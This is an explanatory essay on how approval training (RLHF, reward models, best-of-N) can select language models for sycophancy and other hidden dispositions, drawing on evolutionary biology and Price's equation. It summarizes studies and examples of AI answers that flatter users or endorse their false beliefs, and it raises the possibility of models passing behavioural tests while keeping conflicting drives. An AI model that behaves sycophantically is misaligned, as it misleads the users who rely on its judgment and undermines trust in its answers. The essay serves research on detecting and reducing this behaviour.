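# Sycophancy and approval training: directional selection or drift in AI models' hidden dispositions?

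## What would it mean for approval to select an AI model's hidden dispositions?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that generate text, and developers train these models partly by rewarding answers that people like. The resulting assistants often agree with people who are wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who asked whether it was wrong to leave bags of trash on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. OpenAI's model GPT-4o answered that the person was not at fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable". A human who answered the same question disagreed, saying that parks don't provide bins because they expect visitors to take their trash home, and that bins attract vermin. Researchers call the model's behavior sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when the facts or good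 judgment call for correction.

Keeping the answers people like and discarding the others works somewhat like breeding animals. A pigeon breeder who keeps only the birds with the largest tails will get larger tails, and may also get other changes the breeder never looked for. Selecting answers by approval could similarly change a model's hidden dispositions. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave a certain way in a certain kind of situation, and it is hidden if nobody measures it at the time of training and release, even if users could notice it. Approval might push hidden dispositions steadily in one direction across releases, or they might drift, up in one version and down in the next. Sycophancy is a natural place to start looking because approval seems to have changed it even though no developer asked for it.

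### Kinds of sycophancy, and how much agreement is too much

One kind of sycophancy is yielding to pushback, where the model gives a correct answer but drops it when the user objects ("Are you sure?"). Another is echoing what the user already believes, about politics or plain fact. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates the factual version with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. Agreeing with this user is sycophantic, but agreeing with a user who answers 6 is not. Telling users how clever they are is a different behavior that should be scored separately.

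The trash answer belongs to a third kind, validating the user's conduct, where there is no fact to check. Cheng and colleagues measure it using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, the eight models they tested offered emotional validation 76% of the time, against 22% for human respondents, and accepted the user's framing of the problem 90% of the time, against 60%. On Reddit posts where the community judged that the poster had behaved badly, the models cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average. The community's verdict is just the top comment, a rough measure of good judgment, and the researchers don't treat the human advice as the correct answer either.

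These kinds of sycophancy do not reliably occur together. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model in that study, but an earlier study with a different measure had ranked it the most sycophantic. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) lists five approaches to measuring sycophancy: giving the model a made-up user biography, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, pairing an image with a false description, and having a second model judge the answers. None of the studies it reviewed asked people whether the answers seemed sycophantic. A claim that one model is "more sycophantic" than another therefore means very little without a named measure.

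*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) put eight models under pressure from users and found that the type of task explained far more of the variation in yielding than the model family did. The models almost always held on to well-established facts, but on puzzles they gave way more often as the number of clues needed to refute the user's answer went up.

That result raises a problem, because giving way is sometimes the right thing to do. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that counts a response as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a flattering self-description, the answer must shift toward that cue, and the shift must make the answer less grounded in truth, for instance by dropping a needed correction. The rule therefore doesn't count it as sycophancy when a model acknowledges someone's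 grief or changes its answer because the user supplied new evidence. So far the rule has been tested only in a pilot on 48 items.

A user's opinion can itself be evidence, which makes sycophancy harder to distinguish from reasonable updating. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ask a model for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion coming from the user. They count as sycophancy any shift that appears only because the opinion is the user's. This method needs no correct answer, so it works on moral and cultural questions. It could miss some sycophancy, since a model may take the third party's view as a hint about the user's own, and it could overcount where users know more than a stranger would. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) adds that some conformity reflects the model's own uncertainty.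 A pushback test that counts every changed answer as sycophancy will wrongly include those cases.

### How developers make an assistant

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting "base model" to an author who can write many characters. Flatterers and blunt critics both appear in the documents, so the base model can produce either. On the paper's account, later training picks out and refines one character, the assistant.

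The developer next uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers written by people or by existing models. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company tries to score, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

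Having people score every answer would be too slow, so developers usually train a reward model to do it. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. Approval training includes both methods, along with any other that trains a model toward answers that people, or models standing in for people, rate highly.

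The reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gives the agreeing answers to some prompt 1.2 on average and the correcting ones 0.9, the gap is 0.3, and training on that prompt favors agreement even though nobody wrote "agree with the user" into the instructions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formalizes this with a covariance formula.

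After training produces a candidate model, the developer still has to approve it. In 2025, OpenAI checked candidates with automated test sets, safety checks and hands-on testing by experts. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with everyone else's. After that, people decided whether to launch. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year, and withdrew the April 2025 update within days because it flattered users too much.

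A selector is any person or process that determines which answers or model versions are kept, such as a human rater, a reward model, an AI judge, an A/B test or a release decision. Many selectors act on a model during its development.

### Selection among answers and among versions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring resemble each other in this respect. He stated these principles without mentioning genes and applied them to every level of biological organization.

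Answers in a training run loosely meet all three conditions for selection. They vary, since a model asked the same question twice may flatter the user once and correct them once. They succeed unequally, because the reward model scores one answer above the other. The weight update then makes later answers resemble the higher-scoring one, which serves as inheritance. A training run repeats this loop many times.

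Approval also selects among whole model versions. Developers build candidates with different data or different mixtures of reward signals and release some of them, and those releases shape later models. A generation here is one release in a developer's line of models, linked to earlier releases by weights, data, judges or design choices. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes such links, including fine-tuning from a parent checkpoint (a saved copy of an earlier model's weights) and reusing its training data. This process has far fewer rounds of selection than training does. Having, say, five updates a year, each picked from a limited set of candidates, leaves much more room for luck, just as chance plays a larger part in the evolution of small populations than of large ones.

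The effect of selection on a trait depends on what the selector favors. Directional selection moves the trait the same way each time. Stabilizing selection holds it near an intermediate value, as when a developer marks down both fawning and rudeness. Drift is change with no consistent direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports that some philosophers define selection as discriminate sampling and drift as indiscriminate sampling.

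A developer might pick each new version of a model for its coding skill. If the best coder happens to be a bit more flattering in one release and a bit less in the next, flattery is drifting. But if better coders were reliably more flattering, the same choices would raise flattery at every release. Biologists call this a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selection on another trait that tends to occur with it. They routinely look for such changes. For example, *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* reports an experiment in which researchers bred flies for their response to alcohol and then tested whether other traits had changed too.

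Nobody selects on hidden dispositions directly, because nobody measures them. They can move in a steady direction only if they are correlated with something the selector can observe. Marks and colleagues suggest why such a correlation might exist. If training refines a character, rewarding one behavior also makes the character's other traits more likely.

AI researchers often use "drift" for any kind of change. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, uses it for orderly changes in features such as license and language from parent models to their descendants. In biology, drift means random change, which is nearly the opposite.

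Developers can also counter-select, by deliberately training or testing releases against a trait once somebody has noticed it. This makes the historical record hard to interpret, as a thought experiment discussed in the encyclopedia shows. One type of organism leaves six offspring in warm years and four in cold years, a second type does the reverse, and warm and cold years are equally likely. Over a long stretch neither type should be expected to gain, so the numbers look like drift, although strong selection operates every year. Sycophancy that rises with approval training in one release and falls with counter-selection in the next would leave the same sort of trace. Telling selection from drift therefore requires knowing what the selectors were doing at the time, as well as the scores.

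### Where the comparison with biology is loose

Training adjusts one model rather than breeding a population, and it does so in many small gradient steps, each changing the weights slightly in whatever direction raises the score. For this reason *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) classes everything inside a single run as "developmental optimisation", closer to an organism growing up, and reserves the term "evolution" for whole trained models and their lineages. That seems right as biology, but the classification makes little difference to the direction of change, since a reward that favors agreement pushes toward agreement either way. It matters more for drift, because one model has no population for chance to sample from. The nearest equivalent is the randomness in which answers the model produces during training and the order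 in which prompts arrive.

A model can also pass what it learns in training directly to its successor, unlike a blacksmith, whose children do not inherit his strong arms. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the older theory that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired, and distinguishes it from Darwinian selection among existing variants. AI development involves both at once, so a trait could change faster than it would in biological evolution.

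Unlike natural selection, training is guided by developers, who choose what to reward, try to predict the side effects and step in when something goes wrong. Dog breeding is therefore a better analogy than the evolution of wild wolves. But foresight helps only with traits that someone has thought to look at, so hidden dispositions probably change in roughly the way traits do in nature.

A new generation of models may also start from fresh pre-training. It then inherits no weights, and an old disposition survives only if the data, the judges or the design choices bring it back, which they might well do. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that in documented cases over 98% of the material in leading developers' alignment training is synthetic, so text from older models can carry old habits into new ones, including models from other companies.

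### Four tests for telling selection from drift

Biologists who see a trait change in a laboratory population have to work out whether selection or chance moved it, and their checks carry over reasonably well. Directional selection becomes the better explanation if:

1. Independent lines of models move the same way (parallel lines).
2. The change grows with the amount of pressure applied (dose).
3. The selector's measured preference predicts the direction of the change (preference).
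4. The change reverses when the selector changes (reversal).

Breeding several lines in parallel helps distinguish selection from drift. *Artificial selection for nonreproductive host killing in a native parasitoid* describes an experiment on parasitoid wasps, which kill a fruit-fly pest. Researchers divided wasps from one diverse population into six lines of 100 males and 100 females each. For seven generations, they bred three lines for a higher killing rate and left the other three unselected. Drift changes each line at random, so it is an unlikely explanation if all three selected lines diverge from the controls in the same direction. *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations* applies the same reasoning to unrelated natural populations that evolve the same trait in similar environments.

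Unlike wasps in sealed cages, AI models from different companies are not isolated from one another. They learn from much of the same internet text and sometimes from each other's output, so if several lines of models become more sycophantic together, the cause may be a shared ingredient. Biased variation is another possible cause. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), researchers had agents built on language models answer arithmetic problems for payment, then copied the successful agents' instructions with small changes. Undesirable traits emerged that the market did not directly reward. The researchers also ran a neutral version in which copying and variation continued but success brought no extra copies, so any trend there must come from the way the copies vary. Commercial model releases have no neutral version for comparison, so parallel movement among them is only suggestive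 evidence of selection.

The dose criterion requires stronger selection to produce more change. The wasp researchers estimated how much the killing rate changed in proportion to the selection they had applied. For a model, the dose might be the number of reinforcement learning steps or the weight that the developer gives to user ratings. The same selection pressure produces different amounts of change at different starting points. In the encyclopedia's worked example, a favored gene variant rises from 50% to 56% of the population in one generation, but the same advantage raises it only from 90% to 92%. A model that already agrees with nearly everything has little room to agree more, so a small change in its behavior does not show how strong the selection is.

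Preference is probably the most informative of the four, because it lets researchers predict the direction of change before they see the outcome. They can measure the reward gap directly by checking whether raters, reward models or AI judges score agreeing answers above correcting ones. If the gap is positive and sycophancy then rises, the result matches what selection predicts, whereas drift predicts no particular direction. The main complication is that developers mix several reward signals. One signal may favor agreement while a stronger one punishes it, in which case the combined preference is the one that matters.

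Reversal means replacing the selector, or flipping its preference, and checking whether the trait follows. If the trait turns back, that is strong evidence of selection, but if it doesn't, that is weaker evidence against it. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* describes an experiment that selected fish for size in both directions and, as its title suggests, got a response in only one, so real selection can fail this test.

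Drift could pass any one of these tests by chance, but it would be unlikely to pass the preference, dose and reversal tests in the same experiment. Evidence deserves more weight the closer it comes to passing all three together. Observations of released products are uncontrolled, so they will mostly be limited to the parallel-lines test.

### Why sycophancy is only indirect evidence

At OpenAI, at least, sycophancy has itself been a hidden disposition. The company had discussed the risk internally before its April 2025 update, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. It has since said it is adding such tests. Researchers outside the companies often measure the trait. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores every released checkpoint of three training pipelines on thousands of advice questions, Reddit disputes and loaded statements, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers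 a questionnaire-style measure that its developers validated with methods from psychology. Sycophancy no longer counts as hidden where developers run tests like these before release.

Sycophancy is limited as evidence about traits that are still hidden. It is an unusually easy target for approval, because the agreement appears in the answer and people can enjoy it immediately. By contrast, a rater comparing two short answers never sees how a model behaves when it discovers its own mistake halfway through a long, unwatched task. The reward gap for that behavior may be zero, in which case only a correlated response to selection on another trait could move it in a steady direction. If approval turns out to select for sycophancy, that would show that approval can move a trait nobody requested, but not that it moves every such trait or moves them as far.

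Falling sycophancy scores are just as hard to interpret, because once developers select against a trait, the score can improve while whatever produced the behavior stays in place. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* raises the general possibility that models pass behavioral tests but keep drives that conflict with what their developers intended. A model that has stopped giving users undeserved praise may or may not have changed in other ways.

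Measuring a disposition stops it from being hidden, so researchers have to measure it after selection has taken place. They can take a model whose developers never tested it for some trait and test it themselves. Or they can train a model on approval alone, keep the trait out of every score, and measure it only at the end. The second kind of experiment comes closest to answering the question directly, because the researchers know exactly what the selector could and could not see.

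## How does training on approval shift a trait nobody asked for?

Reward models score whole answers, so training on their scores promotes whatever else the high-scoring answers have in common. Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia give an exact formula for this side effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They wrote it to explain sycophancy, but it applies to any feature that can be given a number, such as an answer's length or whether it claims to have checked a source.

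### How training reweights a model's answers

A model that gets the same question a thousand times will give a spread of answers, some far more often than others. Researchers call this spread the model's policy. Shapira and colleagues start with a base policy, meaning the model before approval training, and a reward model that stays fixed. Training then looks for a new policy that earns high rewards without moving too far from the base policy. It maximizes

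average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base policy

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the optimization pressure. When β is close to zero, moving away costs so much that the policy hardly changes. When β is large, the policy can go a long way in search of reward.

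This problem has an exact solution. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average weight across the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. An answer with twice the average weight becomes twice as likely, and one with half the average weight becomes half as likely. In this idealized version, training changes how common the base model's existing answers are but adds no new ones.

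Now let g stand for the trait of interest, with g = 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and g = 0 if it doesn't. After training, the average of g is the old average of (g × weight), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g, and using the fact that Z is the average weight, gives

change in g = [average of (g × weight) − (average of g) × (average weight)] / Z

Statisticians call the expression in square brackets the covariance of g and the weight. It is positive if answers with the trait tend to have above-average weights, negative if they tend to have below-average weights, and zero if the trait and the weight are unrelated. So the result is

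change in g = Cov(g, weight) / Z

The right-hand side of this formula describes only the base model and the reward model, not the developer's intentions, so researchers could in principle calculate the direction of the change before training begins.

### The same formula in evolutionary biology

Biologists have used this formula for decades. George Price was an engineer at IBM until the age of 44, when he quit to work on evolutionary genetics, as Frank (1995) recounts in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*. Three years later Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, published a new mathematical treatment of "selection in general". The modern version, which Gardner (2020) derives in *Price's equation made clear*, splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

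change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) + average of (fitness × difference between parent and offspring)

Fitness here is relative: a parent's share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so it averages one across the population. The first part of the equation is selection, and the second is transmission, which covers any systematic difference between parents and their offspring.

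Price's equation applies to a language model if we treat the base model's possible answers to one prompt as the parents. An answer's fitness is then its probability after training divided by its probability before, which is its weight divided by Z. Price's second term is zero because an answer that agreed with the user before training still agrees afterwards. Putting the fitness into the first term gives exactly the formula of Shapira and colleagues, though their paper doesn't cite Price.

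Price intended his equation to apply outside genetics. One of his examples is a course that some students fail. If a student's chance of passing depends on IQ, and the course doesn't change anyone's IQ, the covariance term in his equation gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. Approval training, in the ideal case, raises agreement in the same way, by changing which answers are kept. Behavioral scientists have also treated the alternative actions of a single animal as a population under selection. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes this for a pigeon that gets food for pecking a key. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends Price's equation to learning algorithms.

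Frank credits three independent discoveries of the covariance term, by Alan Robertson in 1966, C. C. Li in 1967 and Price in 1970. Robertson (1966), in *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle*, studied how farmers remove cows from a herd and how a cow's longevity relates to her milk yield. Biologists now call this term the Robertson–Price identity, and Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, point out that it is enough for a single episode of selection, where there is no transmission to consider.

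Price's equation makes no predictions by itself, since it follows from the definitions of its terms and would hold whatever had happened. Some critics therefore call it empty. If a training run produced more agreement by luck, one could still calculate a covariance afterwards. Gardner removes luck by defining fitness as a parent's expected number of offspring, averaged over all possible outcomes.

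The reward model does something similar for answers by fixing each one's expected success in advance. Together with the assumption that training finds the best policy, this turns the identity into a prediction that could be wrong. It also makes the preference test from the previous section precise by defining the relevant preference as the covariance between agreement and the weights.

### A worked example

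Suppose that a base model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers. Suppose also that all agreeing answers get the same reward, that all correcting answers get the same lower reward, and that β times the gap between them is 0.5. If a correcting answer has a weight of 1, an agreeing answer has a weight of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The average weight is 0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7 × 1, or about 1.195. The share of agreeing answers therefore rises from 30% to 0.3 × 1.65 / 1.195, or about 41.4%.

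For any yes-or-no trait that a fraction p of the base model's answers have, the covariance formula becomes

change in p = p(1 − p) × (average weight with the trait − average weight without it) / Z

The table applies this to some other starting points and gaps.

| Agreement before training | β × reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | 41.4% |
| 30% | −0.5 | 20.6% |
| 50% | +0.5 | 62.2% |
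| 2% | +0.5 | 3.3% |
| 2% | +5 | 75.2% |

In the simplest form of the reversal test, the reward model prefers corrections to agreement, and the same training procedure makes the model less sycophantic.

The same gap adds more than 11 percentage points to a trait's rate when it starts at 30%, but little more than one when it starts at 2%. This is because the shift depends on p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no trait, which is largest when half of the answers have the trait and falls to zero when all or none do. Shapira and colleagues note that a model that is confident of a fact, whatever the user believes, has almost no variation for training to amplify. This pressure should therefore affect models most on questions where they are unsure.

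A rare behavior stays rare only under weak pressure. When β × gap is 5, agreement climbs from 2% to 75%. But no amount of pressure makes the ideal model produce a behavior that the base model never shows, because multiplying zero by a large weight still gives zero.

When β is small, there is a simpler approximation:

change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

This approximation predicts a rise of 10.5 points in the first row of the table, where the exact rise is 11.4. It is useful because it depends only on average rewards, which researchers can measure by scoring a sample of each kind of answer.

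A trait nobody asked for will therefore shift if the base model's answers vary in it and that variation is correlated with reward. In the ideal model, it makes no difference whether the trait causes the high score or merely accompanies it. The difference matters to breeders and field biologists, because a trait can accompany survival without being genetically linked to it. In 26 years of data on superb fairy-wrens, a small Australian bird, Hajduk and colleagues found that heavier nestlings were more likely to survive but found no sign of a genetic link between weight and survival, so the apparent selection on weight would probably not make later generations heavier. An answer has no such split between body and genes, because training copies the entire text, including whatever came along with the part the raters liked.

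### When more pressure reverses the change

In the worked example, more pressure produces more of the same change, but that depends on all answers of one kind having the same reward. If rewards vary within each kind, more pressure can reverse the direction of the change.

Shapira and colleagues give a construction in which every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while corrections usually get 0 but occasionally get much more. If one correction in ten gets a reward of 4, corrections average 0.4, less than agreement. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 31.8% when the pressure β is 0.2 but falls to 15.5% when β is 1. Under weak pressure the result depends on average reward, but under strong pressure it depends mostly on the highest-reward answers, which here are corrections. Conversely, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even when corrections score better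 on average.

This complicates the dose test. As β grows, the trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward among the model's current answers, which differ from its original ones. The trait can therefore rise and then fall as pressure increases, even if the selector stays the same.

Developers can also apply selection without training at all. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the winner. The change in a trait is then

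change in g = N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1))

where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. An answer at the median has U = 0.5, and the best possible answer has U = 1. Unlike the formula for training, this one needs no assumption about how well an optimizer works, because it describes the sampling procedure itself.

Best-of-N selection depends only on how the answers rank, so a tiny but reliable preference can have a large effect. Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with the user, and all of them score higher than every correction, even if only slightly. The winning answer then agrees with the user unless all N draws are corrections, so it agrees 51% of the time with two draws and 76% with four. If the agreeing answers always rank last, the figures are 9% and just under 1%.

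### How raters' choices become a reward gap

Optimization amplifies a reward gap but doesn't create one. In approval training, the gap comes from the human comparisons used to train the reward model. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a difference of about 0.4 means the higher-scoring answer wins 60% of the time. Training works in reverse, converting win rates into reward differences. Each difference is the log-odds of winning, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.

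Comparing two agreeing answers doesn't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction, so Shapira and colleagues look only at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They average the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins each pair. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and there are enough of them, this average equals the reward gap. A positive average is then enough for weak optimization to increase agreement.

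The bias is toward agreeing with the user, not toward one side of a debate. Raters could favor an answer that agrees with a climate skeptic and also favor one that agrees with the skeptic's opponent. Balancing the training data between the two sides would then not remove the bias.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that raters are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's views. They may find agreement kinder or more supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as when a chatbot asks its users which of two replies they prefer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent raters would, but they don't test it.

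Agreeing answers can win most of their comparisons and still get a lower average reward than corrections, because the reward gap is an average of log-odds, which grow without limit in size as a loss becomes more certain. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth, which perhaps endorses something dangerous, wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are about +0.4 for each of the nine and about −4.6 for the tenth, so the average reward gap is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however close to 100% the agreeing answers' win rate gets.

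The negative average, however, determines the direction of change only while the pressure is very weak. With the numbers in this example, agreement starts to rise once β passes roughly 0.1, and at β = 1 it goes from 30% to 36.7%. Training quickly removes the dangerous answers, and the mildly agreeable ones that remain still score higher than the corrections. Severe penalties for the worst sycophancy may therefore do little to reduce ordinary sycophancy.

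Real raters won't follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so the gap can have the opposite sign from the mixed-pair average. In one constructed case with four possible answers, the mixed-pair average is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. The gap is certain to be positive, however, if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. If all the win rates on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model misjudges them by two percentage points on average, a mixed-pair average above about 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. A uniform win rate of about 56% for agreement would exceed that threshold.

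### What the researchers measured

To find out how often reward gaps occur, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing test sets and added pressure from the user. Some prompts suggest an answer. For example, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat when someone stops exercising, and hesitantly guesses that it does. Other prompts challenge the model's first reply by asking whether it is sure.

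For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user's stance in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the share was slightly higher for the "are you sure" prompts. It was similar for three reward models that ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

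The average reward favored confirming the user's misconception on 30% to 40% of prompts and correcting it on the rest. These were trivia-like questions where raters could look up the answer, so the result is weak evidence about advice or personal conduct, where there is often nothing to look up.

The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of answers came from different instructions and so may differ in tone as well as in agreement. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident, encouraging prose would score the agreeing answers higher even if agreement itself had no effect. In ordinary use, the base model might not link tone and agreement so closely, and the gap in scores could then be smaller. The researchers didn't control for length or emotional tone. At least one prompt also contains no false belief, since it asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

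They then tested whether the gap predicts behavior. They divided the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model from the ones that had supplied the scored answers. As N increased, the share of winning answers that agreed with the user rose on the positive-gap prompts and fell on the negative-gap prompts.

This result does well on the preference and dose tests, and the opposite movement in the two groups is close to a reversal. A reward model that scores agreement higher will obviously pick more agreeing answers, but the experiment also shows that a gap measured on answers one model wrote to order carried over to another model's natural answers. Because best-of-N doesn't change the weights, the experiment cannot show that a model acquires a lasting disposition.

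To study the effect of training, the researchers compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with a version that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The second was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This agrees with the theory, but it comes from a single pair of models, and the rise doesn't follow directly from the measured gaps, most of which favored correction. A minority of prompts with large shifts may have outweighed the rest, or the reward model used in that training run may have favored agreement more than the ones the researchers scored.

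### A penalty for agreement

If the reward gap causes the problem, a developer could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues ask which policy stays closest to the ordinary result of training while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the base model did. The answer is unique. It is the policy that training would produce if the reward for each agreeing answer were lower by

λ = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

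or by nothing if that number is negative. In the worked example λ equals the reward gap, so the penalty cancels the gap and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty leaves the relative probabilities within each group as they would have been, so the best-liked corrections still gain on the other corrections. This is what makes it a minimal change.

The guarantee only keeps agreement from rising above its starting level and does nothing about the 30%. A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much compute at scale, so the researchers derive a version with a single λ for all prompts, which keeps average agreement constant.

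In either version, the developer needs a detector for whether an answer agrees with the user during training, and needs to know on which prompts the user is wrong. Detectors make mistakes, and a model trained to score well may learn to exploit them, for example by endorsing a false belief through selective emphasis instead of saying "you're right". The researchers didn't train a model with their penalty, so their work doesn't show how much it would reduce sycophancy or helpfulness. They cite an earlier experiment in which Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

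The penalty can't be used on hidden dispositions, because a developer has to measure a trait to penalize it. The covariance formula would apply even to a trait that nobody had measured or thought to name.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

The theory assumes an unlimited supply of comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them as well as possible. Real reward models learn from limited data and make errors, which strong optimization tends to find. The theory also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Common algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) target roughly that solution but may stop well short of it. Shapira and colleagues accept that these approximations could alter the effect they predict, but argue that the same mechanism still operates.

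For hidden dispositions, the most important assumption is that training can adjust the answers to each prompt separately. In a real model the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so rewarding agreement about muscle and fat could change how the model responds to a business plan or to a bug in its own code. The formula gives the change only on prompts where a reward model scored the answers, because without rewards there is no covariance to calculate. Any change on prompts that never came up in training depends on how the network generalizes, which the theory doesn't model and researchers have to find out by experiment.

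## Do the people and models that give approval favor agreement?

Researchers have looked for a preference for agreement in raters' past choices, in the scores of reward models and AI judges, and in users' opinions of their conversations. The preference they found is smaller and less consistent than one might expect from how often assistants flatter people.

### An early look at raters and reward models

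*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being picked when the other features stay the same.

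The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it was not fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

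An answer can have both features when the user is right. To see which is preferred when the user is wrong, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed. They wanted the agreeing replies to be as convincing as possible, so they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

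They then scored the replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. The agreeing reply scored higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 had rated most likely to be true, the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

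These crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so when they chose an agreeing reply, it had probably persuaded them rather than confirmed something they already believed. Better fact-checking might fix that kind of mistake, but it would do less about raters who like having their own opinions confirmed.

The researchers also tested how well the reward model could filter out sycophantic answers. They instructed a model to agree with misconceptions, generated 4,096 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were still sycophantic. With a selector that always preferred a truthful reply, the figure would have been about 25%, presumably because some sets contained no truthful reply. The reward model did somewhat better when the researchers began the conversation with an exchange in which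 the user asked for truthful answers, so its preference depended partly on what the user seemed to want.

### Three groups of raters

Users are often right, so an overall preference for agreeable answers doesn't show that raters like sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate sycophancy from warranted agreement. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used an AI grader to label users' claims with categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of three human labelers 92% of the time.

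The 41,783 graded instances come from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote on answers, usually from two different models. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study differences in values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

The agreeability gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

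| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
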